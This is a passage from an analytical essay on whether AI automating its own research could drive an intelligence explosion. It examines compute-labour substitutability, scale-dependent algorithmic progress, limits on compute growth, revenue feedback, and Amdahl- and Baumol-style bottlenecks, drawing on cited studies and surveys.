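Another approach is to ask researchers how much they think abundant labour would help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, each as capable as the original and 30 times faster, which would increase labour 900-fold. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

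The interviewer asked how much faster a large past project would have gone, and how long the company would take to make several years' worth of normal progress. The table shows the second answer converted to a speed-up.

| Researcher | Past project | Overall pace | Gain in experiment speed from using smaller scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 1.5 to 3 times faster | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
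| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | Massive, but no figure |
| 5 | No figure | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

Forethought summarises this as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up. In the CES formula with equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a 2-fold speed-up at σ = 0.5 and a 20-fold one at σ = 0.93, so the whole range implies that compute and labour are complements. But if compute has a weight of 0.59, as OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute in 2024 suggests, σ = 1 gives only a 16-fold speed-up, so the most optimistic estimate of 20-fold implies that they are substitutes. Converting speed-ups to values of σ is rough under either weighting, because someone who fits ten years of progress into two has only two years of growth in compute. This may be why the fourth researcher expected a 10-fold speed-up over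 a short period and about 3-fold over a longer one.

Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. They disagreed most about how much better management of people and chips would help. The third researcher thought better management could speed up a project 10- to 100-fold, while the fifth estimated a gain of 5%. One argued that companies already schedule their chips carefully, especially for large runs. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that companies with abundant labour would find more of them.

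The researchers agreed that faster coding would allow many more small experiments, since these are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. They were unsure whether the results would carry over to larger models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested the idea only on small models could have dropped it.

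These guesses come from five people whom the interviewer found through professional contacts. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. All five gave their guesses before AI agents did much of the coding at their companies.

Other surveys cover compute but don't measure what it could replace. *Resource Democratization* reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between universities and industry. This is consistent with the interviews, because people who are short of skilled colleagues today could still be short of chips after a 900-fold increase in labour. In a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, most experts predicted that unlimited compute would raise progress by 50% or more, but the survey had no matching question about unlimited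 talent.

Some forecasts of this kind assume a value for σ. In one, a fivefold cut in compute would cause a twofold slowdown with today's staff and a 3.5-fold slowdown with automated researchers, because fewer of them could run. The twofold figure comes from a formula that assumes σ = 1, so it isn't evidence about σ.

### Trials that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers can learn little more from existing data. To estimate research effort on language models, they counted papers published in that field, which missed ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, came largely from computer vision. When they counted staff and chips at OpenAI instead, they missed the academic work that OpenAI builds on.

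One proposed experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve their algorithms. Companies normally give more chips to the teams and ideas they believe in, so without random assignment, a comparison of well-supplied and poorly supplied teams would mix the effect of the chips with the quality of the work. A second proposed experiment would test whether methods that succeed in small runs also succeed in large ones, although only a few companies have enough compute to test this at the frontier. One critic of these proposals replied that published machine-learning research probably already contains much of this information, and that studying which research tasks AI can't yet do would be more useful.

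Randomising compute budgets alone would show the value of extra compute, but σ also depends on the value of extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that companies randomise both, and admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version uses AI labour instead of people. It would be cheaper still to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. In the CES version of the idea-production equation, those three answers are just enough to calculate the weight on compute, σ, and λ, the exponent for how much progress rises with total effort.

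The arithmetic suggests, however, that the survey would provide little information about σ, because doubling an input is too small a change. The table shows how much progress speeds up when only labour grows, with equal weights and λ = 1.

| σ | Labour doubled | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 |

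A manager would have to tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain to judge whether researchers and compute are strong complements or strong substitutes. Questions about a hundredfold increase would separate the two cases easily, but no manager has seen one. Experiments with AI labour are more promising, because a laboratory can run a hundred copies of an agent and observe the results.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that varies both inputs in this way, but recent test environments have many of the parts it would need. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI research agent a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops its runs when the money runs out. An experimenter can change the budget and keep everything else fixed. In *TasteVal* (2026), the researcher gets 40 hours on one H100 chip and decides which experiments to run, while a separate agent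 writes the code, so an experimenter can change the researcher and hold compute constant.

*AIRA_2* (2026) comes closer to varying the amount of labour. It measures how results change with the number of AI subagents and the hours they work, and finds that a doubled chip budget is best used to run about 1.4 times as many subagents for about 1.4 times as long. But the budget is the number of subagents multiplied by the hours, so labour and compute rise together, and the results can't show whether one replaces the other.

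The agent runs in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) show why the allocation has to be random. Across 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.55). The extra compute may have improved the results, or agents whose search was going well may have carried on for longer and so used more compute. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of their experiments, by choosing methods that needed less compute.

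Companies could also improve on the original estimates by publishing what they spend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they report compute as a share of all research and development costs, and rates this as highly feasible because they already keep these accounts for budgets and taxes. With several years of figures, researchers would not need to assume that experiments always take a third as much compute as training. The figures would have to separate experimental compute from the inference compute used to run AI systems that do research, since a rise in the total could come from either.

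A trial with agents would be much easier to run than one with human teams, but its experiments would be small. The 40 chip-hours in *TasteVal* are a tiny fraction of the 6.85 million used to develop Olmo 3. Such a trial could show that clever agents need little compute when they work on small models, but it would not show whether the algorithms they find still work, or matter, in the largest training runs.

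## Whether better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs

An algorithm can take little compute to find and still help only in large training runs. This would limit AI self-improvement even if experiments required no compute, because automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent algorithms but be unable to do training runs large enough to benefit from them.

### Where past gains came from

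One widely used estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and swapped one component at a time for an older or alternative version. After each swap, they retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error.

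Most of the differences were small. The largest came from rescaling the model's internal signal before each layer instead of after it, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The savings also overlapped. Reverting four components together raised the compute needed 1.33-fold, well below the 3.55-fold increase expected if the savings had multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

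The results changed when they varied the size of the training run. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the LSTM's avoidable error (the part not due to the unpredictability of text) by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a weak Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 training runs gives a factor of 77.

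A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data also mattered more at scale. Under the older advice, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Later work recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. The two recipes perform about equally well at the scales where researchers worked out the older one, but the newer one does better at larger scales. The table shows the estimated gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of notable models in 2023.

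| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

The first two rows, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the doublings. At the growing scale of notable models, efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. At a fixed scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain was only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, slower than hardware improved.

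These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, about 65,000 times fewer than the 2023 scale. If the measured difference between the slopes of the two curves is off by 25% in either direction, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. The conclusion that most of the gain depended on scale is more robust than the total, since it held under all of these variations.

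The result also affects how to interpret estimates of r, the returns to research. Suppose a developer builds the same kind of modern Transformer every year but makes it larger each time. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a plainer Transformer, even though nobody has discovered anything new. An estimate of r that used the 63% figure as the growth of algorithmic efficiency would therefore count gains from additional compute as gains from research.

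Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using figures from an earlier version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing scale of actual training runs, but only every 13 months at a fixed scale of 10¹⁸ operations. If research effort grew equally fast in both cases, an r of 1.5 would fall to about 0.8, too low for a software intelligence explosion. Almost all of the gain at the fixed scale came from the Transformer, so progress was much slower in a typical year without such a discovery.

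### Two ways to combine algorithms and compute

The usual way of measuring algorithmic efficiency A assumes that it multiplies training compute T to give capability C:

$$C = A\,T$$

An improvement then helps small and large runs by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

$$C = \min(A, T)\,T$$

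Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The table compares the models in arbitrary units, with training compute fixed at 100 in every row but the last.

| A | T | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,600 | 200 | 320,000 | 40,000 |

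In the right-hand column, the first two doublings of efficiency raise capability as usual and the next four add nothing. The software feedback loop depends on AI researchers becoming more capable, so it stalls too. With more compute, the laboratory can use more of the unused algorithms. In the last row, doubling the compute also doubles the efficiency that the laboratory can use, so capability quadruples.

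Past growth in capability can't show which model is right, because the two formulas give identical results for every year as long as A stayed below T while both grew. Telling them apart requires comparing old and new algorithms at several fixed scales. Gundlach and colleagues made such a comparison, and their result falls between the two models. On their fitted curves, the LSTM compute that a Transformer run can replace grows as T to the power 1.4. The power would be 1 if the Transformer's advantage were the same at every scale, and 2 under the extreme model once A exceeds T. Small runs also kept a 20-fold gain, whereas under the extreme model they would gain nothing once A exceeds T.

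Cunningham and colleagues reply to the pessimistic reading by arguing that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have large runs. A laboratory with little compute has no reason to look for a design that works only at a scale it can't reach, and couldn't test one. If compute stopped growing, researchers would presumably look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many such methods exist. The 1.3-fold yearly gain at small scale may understate what a determined search could find, since it comes from a period when the best-funded researchers were mostly looking for methods that suit large runs.

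According to Forethought, dependence on scale could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new algorithms usable, a laboratory that begins automated research at 10³² operations per training run might find many that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. This is a reason to doubt forecasts based on past rates, but not evidence that the unexplored algorithms are numerous or powerful.

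### How much compute past innovations took to find

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the compute used to discover innovations separately from their benefits. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used to develop two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for all the experiments reported in each innovation's original paper.

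The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its largest gains at the 2023 training scale, which is about 300 times as large. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more operations than training GPT-2 took, or with no more hardware than eight H100 chips.

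Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, his conclusion is about discovering algorithms, and his count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. A laboratory with only eight H100s could have invented the Transformer, whose inventors used about a hundredth of that capacity, but it would have missed most of the gains that came with larger runs.

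Discovery also takes more compute than these figures show, because the published experiments leave out failed attempts and most of the papers leave it to later work to show that an idea works at scale. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

Among algorithmic innovations that took a significant number of operations to develop, the compute required grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. If this continued, the median innovation would require 10²⁴ operations in 2028. But the compute used to train notable models grew faster, about 4.1-fold a year, so discovery has come to require less compute relative to the training runs that benefit from it. This somewhat supports the view that researchers can learn from experiments at ever smaller fractions of full size, although the published papers may not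 be typical of work inside the largest companies.

### Gains from data and post-training

Some improvements don't depend much on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the procedure that adjusts a Transformer's parameters gave about the same gain at every size they tested. Muon, another such procedure, also kept its advantage in most of its larger tests. A laboratory could still get such gains if its training runs stopped growing.

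Better training data may be a larger source of efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues could not measure its effect, because they trained every model on the same collection of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with different combinations of published model recipes and text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The gains partly overlapped, so together they came to about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, without larger training runs.

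Patel and Han caution that small runs don't show the full value of work on model design, because much of it made large runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The gains from better data may also be smaller at the frontier, since a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from text of mixed quality. Forethought cites a study of data filtering in which selecting the best text helped at low compute but became harmful when compute was high enough.

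The gains from filtering the same web pages are also limited. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared came from a single archive, Common Crawl. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering as a one-time boost, but they think data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, because AI systems could help create training exercises. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Automated researchers also seem well suited to improving data, since they can train small models on different selections and compare the results.

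Post-training, the stages of training that come after a model has learned from its main body of text, has brought some of the largest recent gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models learn by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the method began to work partly because earlier training had made models good enough to succeed some of the time.

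This suggests a threshold of scale, which today's largest models have already passed. Scale probably still matters above the threshold, because small models trained by reinforcement learning also stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, as Forethought points out. If passing the threshold were enough, a laboratory could keep improving its models by reinforcement learning on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody has yet measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

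The same uncertainty affects the division between the two kinds of innovation. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as giving the same twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and one that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suggests that most software progress may have come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may have come from running a few scale-dependent ideas at larger scale.

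### How fast the supply of compute can grow

If the extreme model were right and algorithms had outpaced compute, capability would scale with T². Progress would then continue only as fast as training runs grew, however many automated researchers a laboratory had.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Training runs have grown faster, by 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, so the largest ones have taken a rising share of the total, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

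Most of this growth comes from spending. Barnett cites a figure that the computing power a dollar buys rises only about 1.3-fold a year, so companies must spend about 2.5 times as much each year to keep capacity growing at 3.3-fold. Four years at that rate would multiply annual spending about 40-fold. Outside investors provide much of the money, so growth depends on how much they expect AI to earn. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI companies could eventually "run out of GDP" if the economy grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments.

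Chip factories are another limit. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI chips used about 15% of the world's chipmaking capacity. That share can double fewer than three times before it reaches 100%, although better designs also get more computing power from the same factory. He expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, because either investment or factory capacity would run short, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

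Data centres also need sites and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect the length of task that AI can complete. They assume that the time horizon H depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, raised to some power γ. They use the idea-production equation for efficiency, with experimental compute as the only research input. In steady growth, efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the growth rate of the time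 horizon is

$$g_H = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g$$

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because it slows training runs and algorithmic progress together.

A check of the assumption about γ compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relation between compute and time horizon was nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, though the line flattened somewhat at the top.

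The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implies. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress needed to reach it comes after the slowdown begins. For example, if growth fell to a third of its former rate, a milestone that was one year away would come two years late, and one that was three years away would come six years late.

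These dates already look too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but Chan and colleagues cite measurements showing that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. Compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up similarly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the long-run rate for training runs. This casts some doubt on the rule that the time horizon and compute grow in proportion, perhaps because reinforcement learning made each unit of compute more useful for long tasks.

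The forecast also can't show whether AI labour could make up for a shortage of compute. Its model treats compute as the only research input, so extra researchers have no effect and a software intelligence explosion is ruled out by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the forecast only for the case where no such explosion happens.

### When revenue buys more compute

Better AI can also relax the compute limit by earning money. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and these allow larger training runs and more research. Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop using a general framework that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published in April 2026. Progress accelerates when the combined strength of three channels exceeds 1:

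$$s + u\,v + u\,w > 1$$

Here s is the strength of the software loop, and u is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. The number v is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more training compute and data, while w is the eventual gain from 1% more research compute, which is used both for experiments and to run AI researchers. The condition assumes that spending on compute and data grows in proportion to revenue.

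Suppose s is 0.6, so the software loop would fade on its own. If u and v are both 0.5 and w is 0.4, the revenue channels add 0.25 and 0.20, bringing the total to 1.05. Progress then accelerates, even though the revenue loop would not be enough alone either. These numbers are illustrative, since several quantities in the condition lack good estimates.

The channel u × v needs no new algorithms, because a company could in principle accelerate progress just by selling better models and spending the proceeds on larger training runs. Compute that grows at a constant percentage rate makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate. For progress to accelerate, the growth rate of compute has to rise, which requires revenue to grow enough with each gain in capability.

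Whether it does depends partly on whose revenue is counted. A single AI company can expand quickly by taking customers and investment from the rest of the economy, and it may be too small to push up the price of chips. For the economy as a whole, u measures how much AI raises total output, and so far the effect looks small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

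The revenue loop is slower than the software loop because each turn involves finding customers, raising money, making chips and connecting data centres to power. A better algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as it is ready. In the earlier example with r at 3, the fifth doubling of efficiency takes less than five days, while the world's computing capacity now takes seven months to double. Over the weeks such an explosion would take, a company would have to rely almost entirely on the chips it already had.

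## How the tasks left to people can hold back the whole

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips would need people for any research task that AI couldn't do. Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of how much those tasks would slow the laboratory down. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only part of a program, because some steps have to run one after another.

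### Amdahl's law

If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. If AI works ten times as fast as the researcher, its part takes 9 days and the project takes 19, which is 5.3 times faster. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, or 9.2 times faster. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the researcher's 10 days remain, so the project can be at most ten times faster. Letting AI and the researcher work at the same time doesn't raise this maximum, because the researcher's part still takes 10 days. Hiring more researchers would help, but the human-task argument is based on the assumption that their number doesn't grow as AI improves.

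As AI becomes ten and then a hundred times faster, the researcher's share of the time grows from 10% to 53% and then to 92%, so each further tenfold speedup saves less time. The first saves 81 days, the second about 8 and the third less than one.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Economists describe a similar effect, called Baumol's cost disease, in terms of money. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two hundred years ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. Musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or musicians would leave for other jobs, so live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. William Baumol generalised this in the 1960s. Activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of spending and slow the growth of the whole economy.

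Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. In their model, the economy needs many tasks that complement one another, and machines gradually take over more of them. Rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain rapid overall growth while other essential tasks lag. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that they therefore emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

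Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to US history. They call the slow tasks weak links, and assume that σ between tasks is below 1 and that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. They find that within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation has therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

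Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for AI are modest. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites two of them: output would be 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

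In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In his example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

These dates are a poor guide to AI research because they depend on how quickly machines take over tasks across a whole economy, including physical work. The mathematics of weak links also applies to AI research, but this research involves fewer kinds of task, and people do most of them at a computer.

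### The ceiling on research

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each task. In practice, a researcher with plenty of AI labour might use it to make up for limited human work, for example by having AI run many extra checks on an idea before deciding whether to pursue it. The CES formula allows for this if σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, instead of how easily compute can replace labour.

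Suppose research consists of many equally weighted tasks, numbered continuously from 0 to 1, with an amount of work xᵢ on task i:

$$R = \left[\int_0^1 x_i^{\rho}\,di\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

If L people do everything, they spread themselves evenly, and research output R equals L. Now AI takes over a share α of the tasks and does an unlimited amount of each. As in the compute argument, the terms for the abundant work shrink to zero and drop out of the sum. The people move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets L/(1 − α). The most research the laboratory can do is therefore

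$$R_{\max} = \left[(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 6 × 10¹¹ |

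At σ = 0, the ceiling is the same as under Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.61 and 90% automation, research speeds up by a factor of 10 because people concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks, and by a further factor of 37 because all the other work is abundant, which puts the ceiling at about 370. Reaching it would take an enormous amount of AI labour. With a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour, the laboratory would work about 200 times faster than people alone.

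The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, and tries values from 0 to 0.83. These values come largely from studies of how capital replaces labour across the economy, so, like the manufacturing figure in the compute argument, they may not hold for AI research.

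In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites more direct evidence from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study's estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, and tasks appeared to be complements in every field. However, the study compared research done by different people and did not examine how research changes with better or worse machines.

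Jones uses σ = 0.5 to calculate how much AI could speed up research at a laboratory with a fixed budget that spends two thirds of it on people and one third on machines and other inputs. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of those machine tasks, and the rest still needed equipment such as microscopes or particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

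The gains are larger if AI also takes over people's tasks. With infinitely good machines, taking over a quarter of those tasks raises the maximum speed-up to 4 times, and taking over 90% raises it to 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of people's tasks, however clever it is. Jones expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, than in fields that rely on experiments. AI research requires a lot of both thinking and experimental compute, so it falls in between.

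### Why "90% automated" says little on its own

A laboratory that says AI does 90% of its research could be working ten times faster, hundreds of times faster or hardly any faster. The speedup depends on the value of σ, what the 90% measures and how well AI does the work.

Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, and writing code used to take half of each researcher's time. AI has then taken over only 45% of the work, and by Amdahl's law research can be at most 1.8 times faster.

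Small differences in the share of work automated also matter a great deal near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves the work left to people, which doubles the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law.

AI can also take over a high percentage of tasks while improving little on the people it replaces. As Benjamin Jones points out, a laboratory has reason to use AI for a task as soon as AI is as cost-effective as a person. At that point, the switch brings no extra progress for the same budget. If AI were only that good at every task, even full automation would leave the pace of research unchanged.

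AI can also create new work for people, because someone has to check what it produces. In the 100-day project, 5 days of checking would raise the researcher's work from 10 days to 15 and lower the maximum speed-up from 10 to 6.7. Jones suggests that AI systems that can reliably check their own work could therefore be important.

### Temporary growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the algorithms that AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that both use compute, and AI can help researchers improve only one of them. Because the compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two processes, A₁ and A₂, as follows:

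$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If each process uses half the compute at first and only the second improves, the gains soon run out.

| Efficiency of the second process | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

This also weakens the feedback loop. A more capable model can still improve the second process, but those improvements no longer do much to make the next model more capable. Progress could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at first and still stall before overall efficiency doubled. It would pick up again only if AI or people found ways to improve the first process.

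Some processes also have little room to improve. If a kernel (a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip) already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, research can at most double its efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster or getting better results from them through prompts and tools. They expect it to help less with the basic design of models, where checking takes more. A spurt of progress could therefore begin well before AI can improve everything that matters.

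### The apple-picking model

Growth spurts can also end because AI runs out of improvements it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to short robots in an orchard. The robots pick cheaply but reach only the low apples, while people can reach all of them. Let q be the share of possible improvements within AI's reach. For each dollar, people find improvements at rate h and AI finds those within its reach at rate m. After spending x_H on people and x_A on AI, the share of improvements still to find is

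$$q\,e^{-(h\,x_H + m\,x_A)} + (1-q)\,e^{-h\,x_H}$$

Suppose AI can find only half of the possible improvements, but finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money. A laboratory should spend only on AI at first, and switch to people when another dollar on either would bring the same progress. At that point, AI has found 89% of the improvements it can find, or 44% of the total. People would have found only 20% for the same money. But spending that amount on AI again would add just 5 percentage points, and AI alone could never find more than half of the total.

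After the switch, people find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as they did before AI arrived. AI has moved the laboratory forward once without permanently speeding up its progress. A more capable model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, which brings another jump. Overall progress might still look smooth, because companies release models often, people's discoveries give AI new things to improve, and AI helps people with their work.

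Counting agents as extra employees is misleading. An agent might find as many improvements as a professional would in a week, but running it twice doesn't give two weeks' worth, because the first run has already found most of what the second could. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

One example is an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026. Over two days, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. It found about 20 that worked together and cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by 11%. Karpathy said he had missed these improvements himself, but didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

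In a public competition to train a small model as quickly as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, an optimizer that people designed, saved 21%. This comparison somewhat understates what AI can do, because training still took 31 minutes when Muon was introduced, so there was more left to improve. The AI systems also used models available by early 2026, and more capable ones may find larger improvements.

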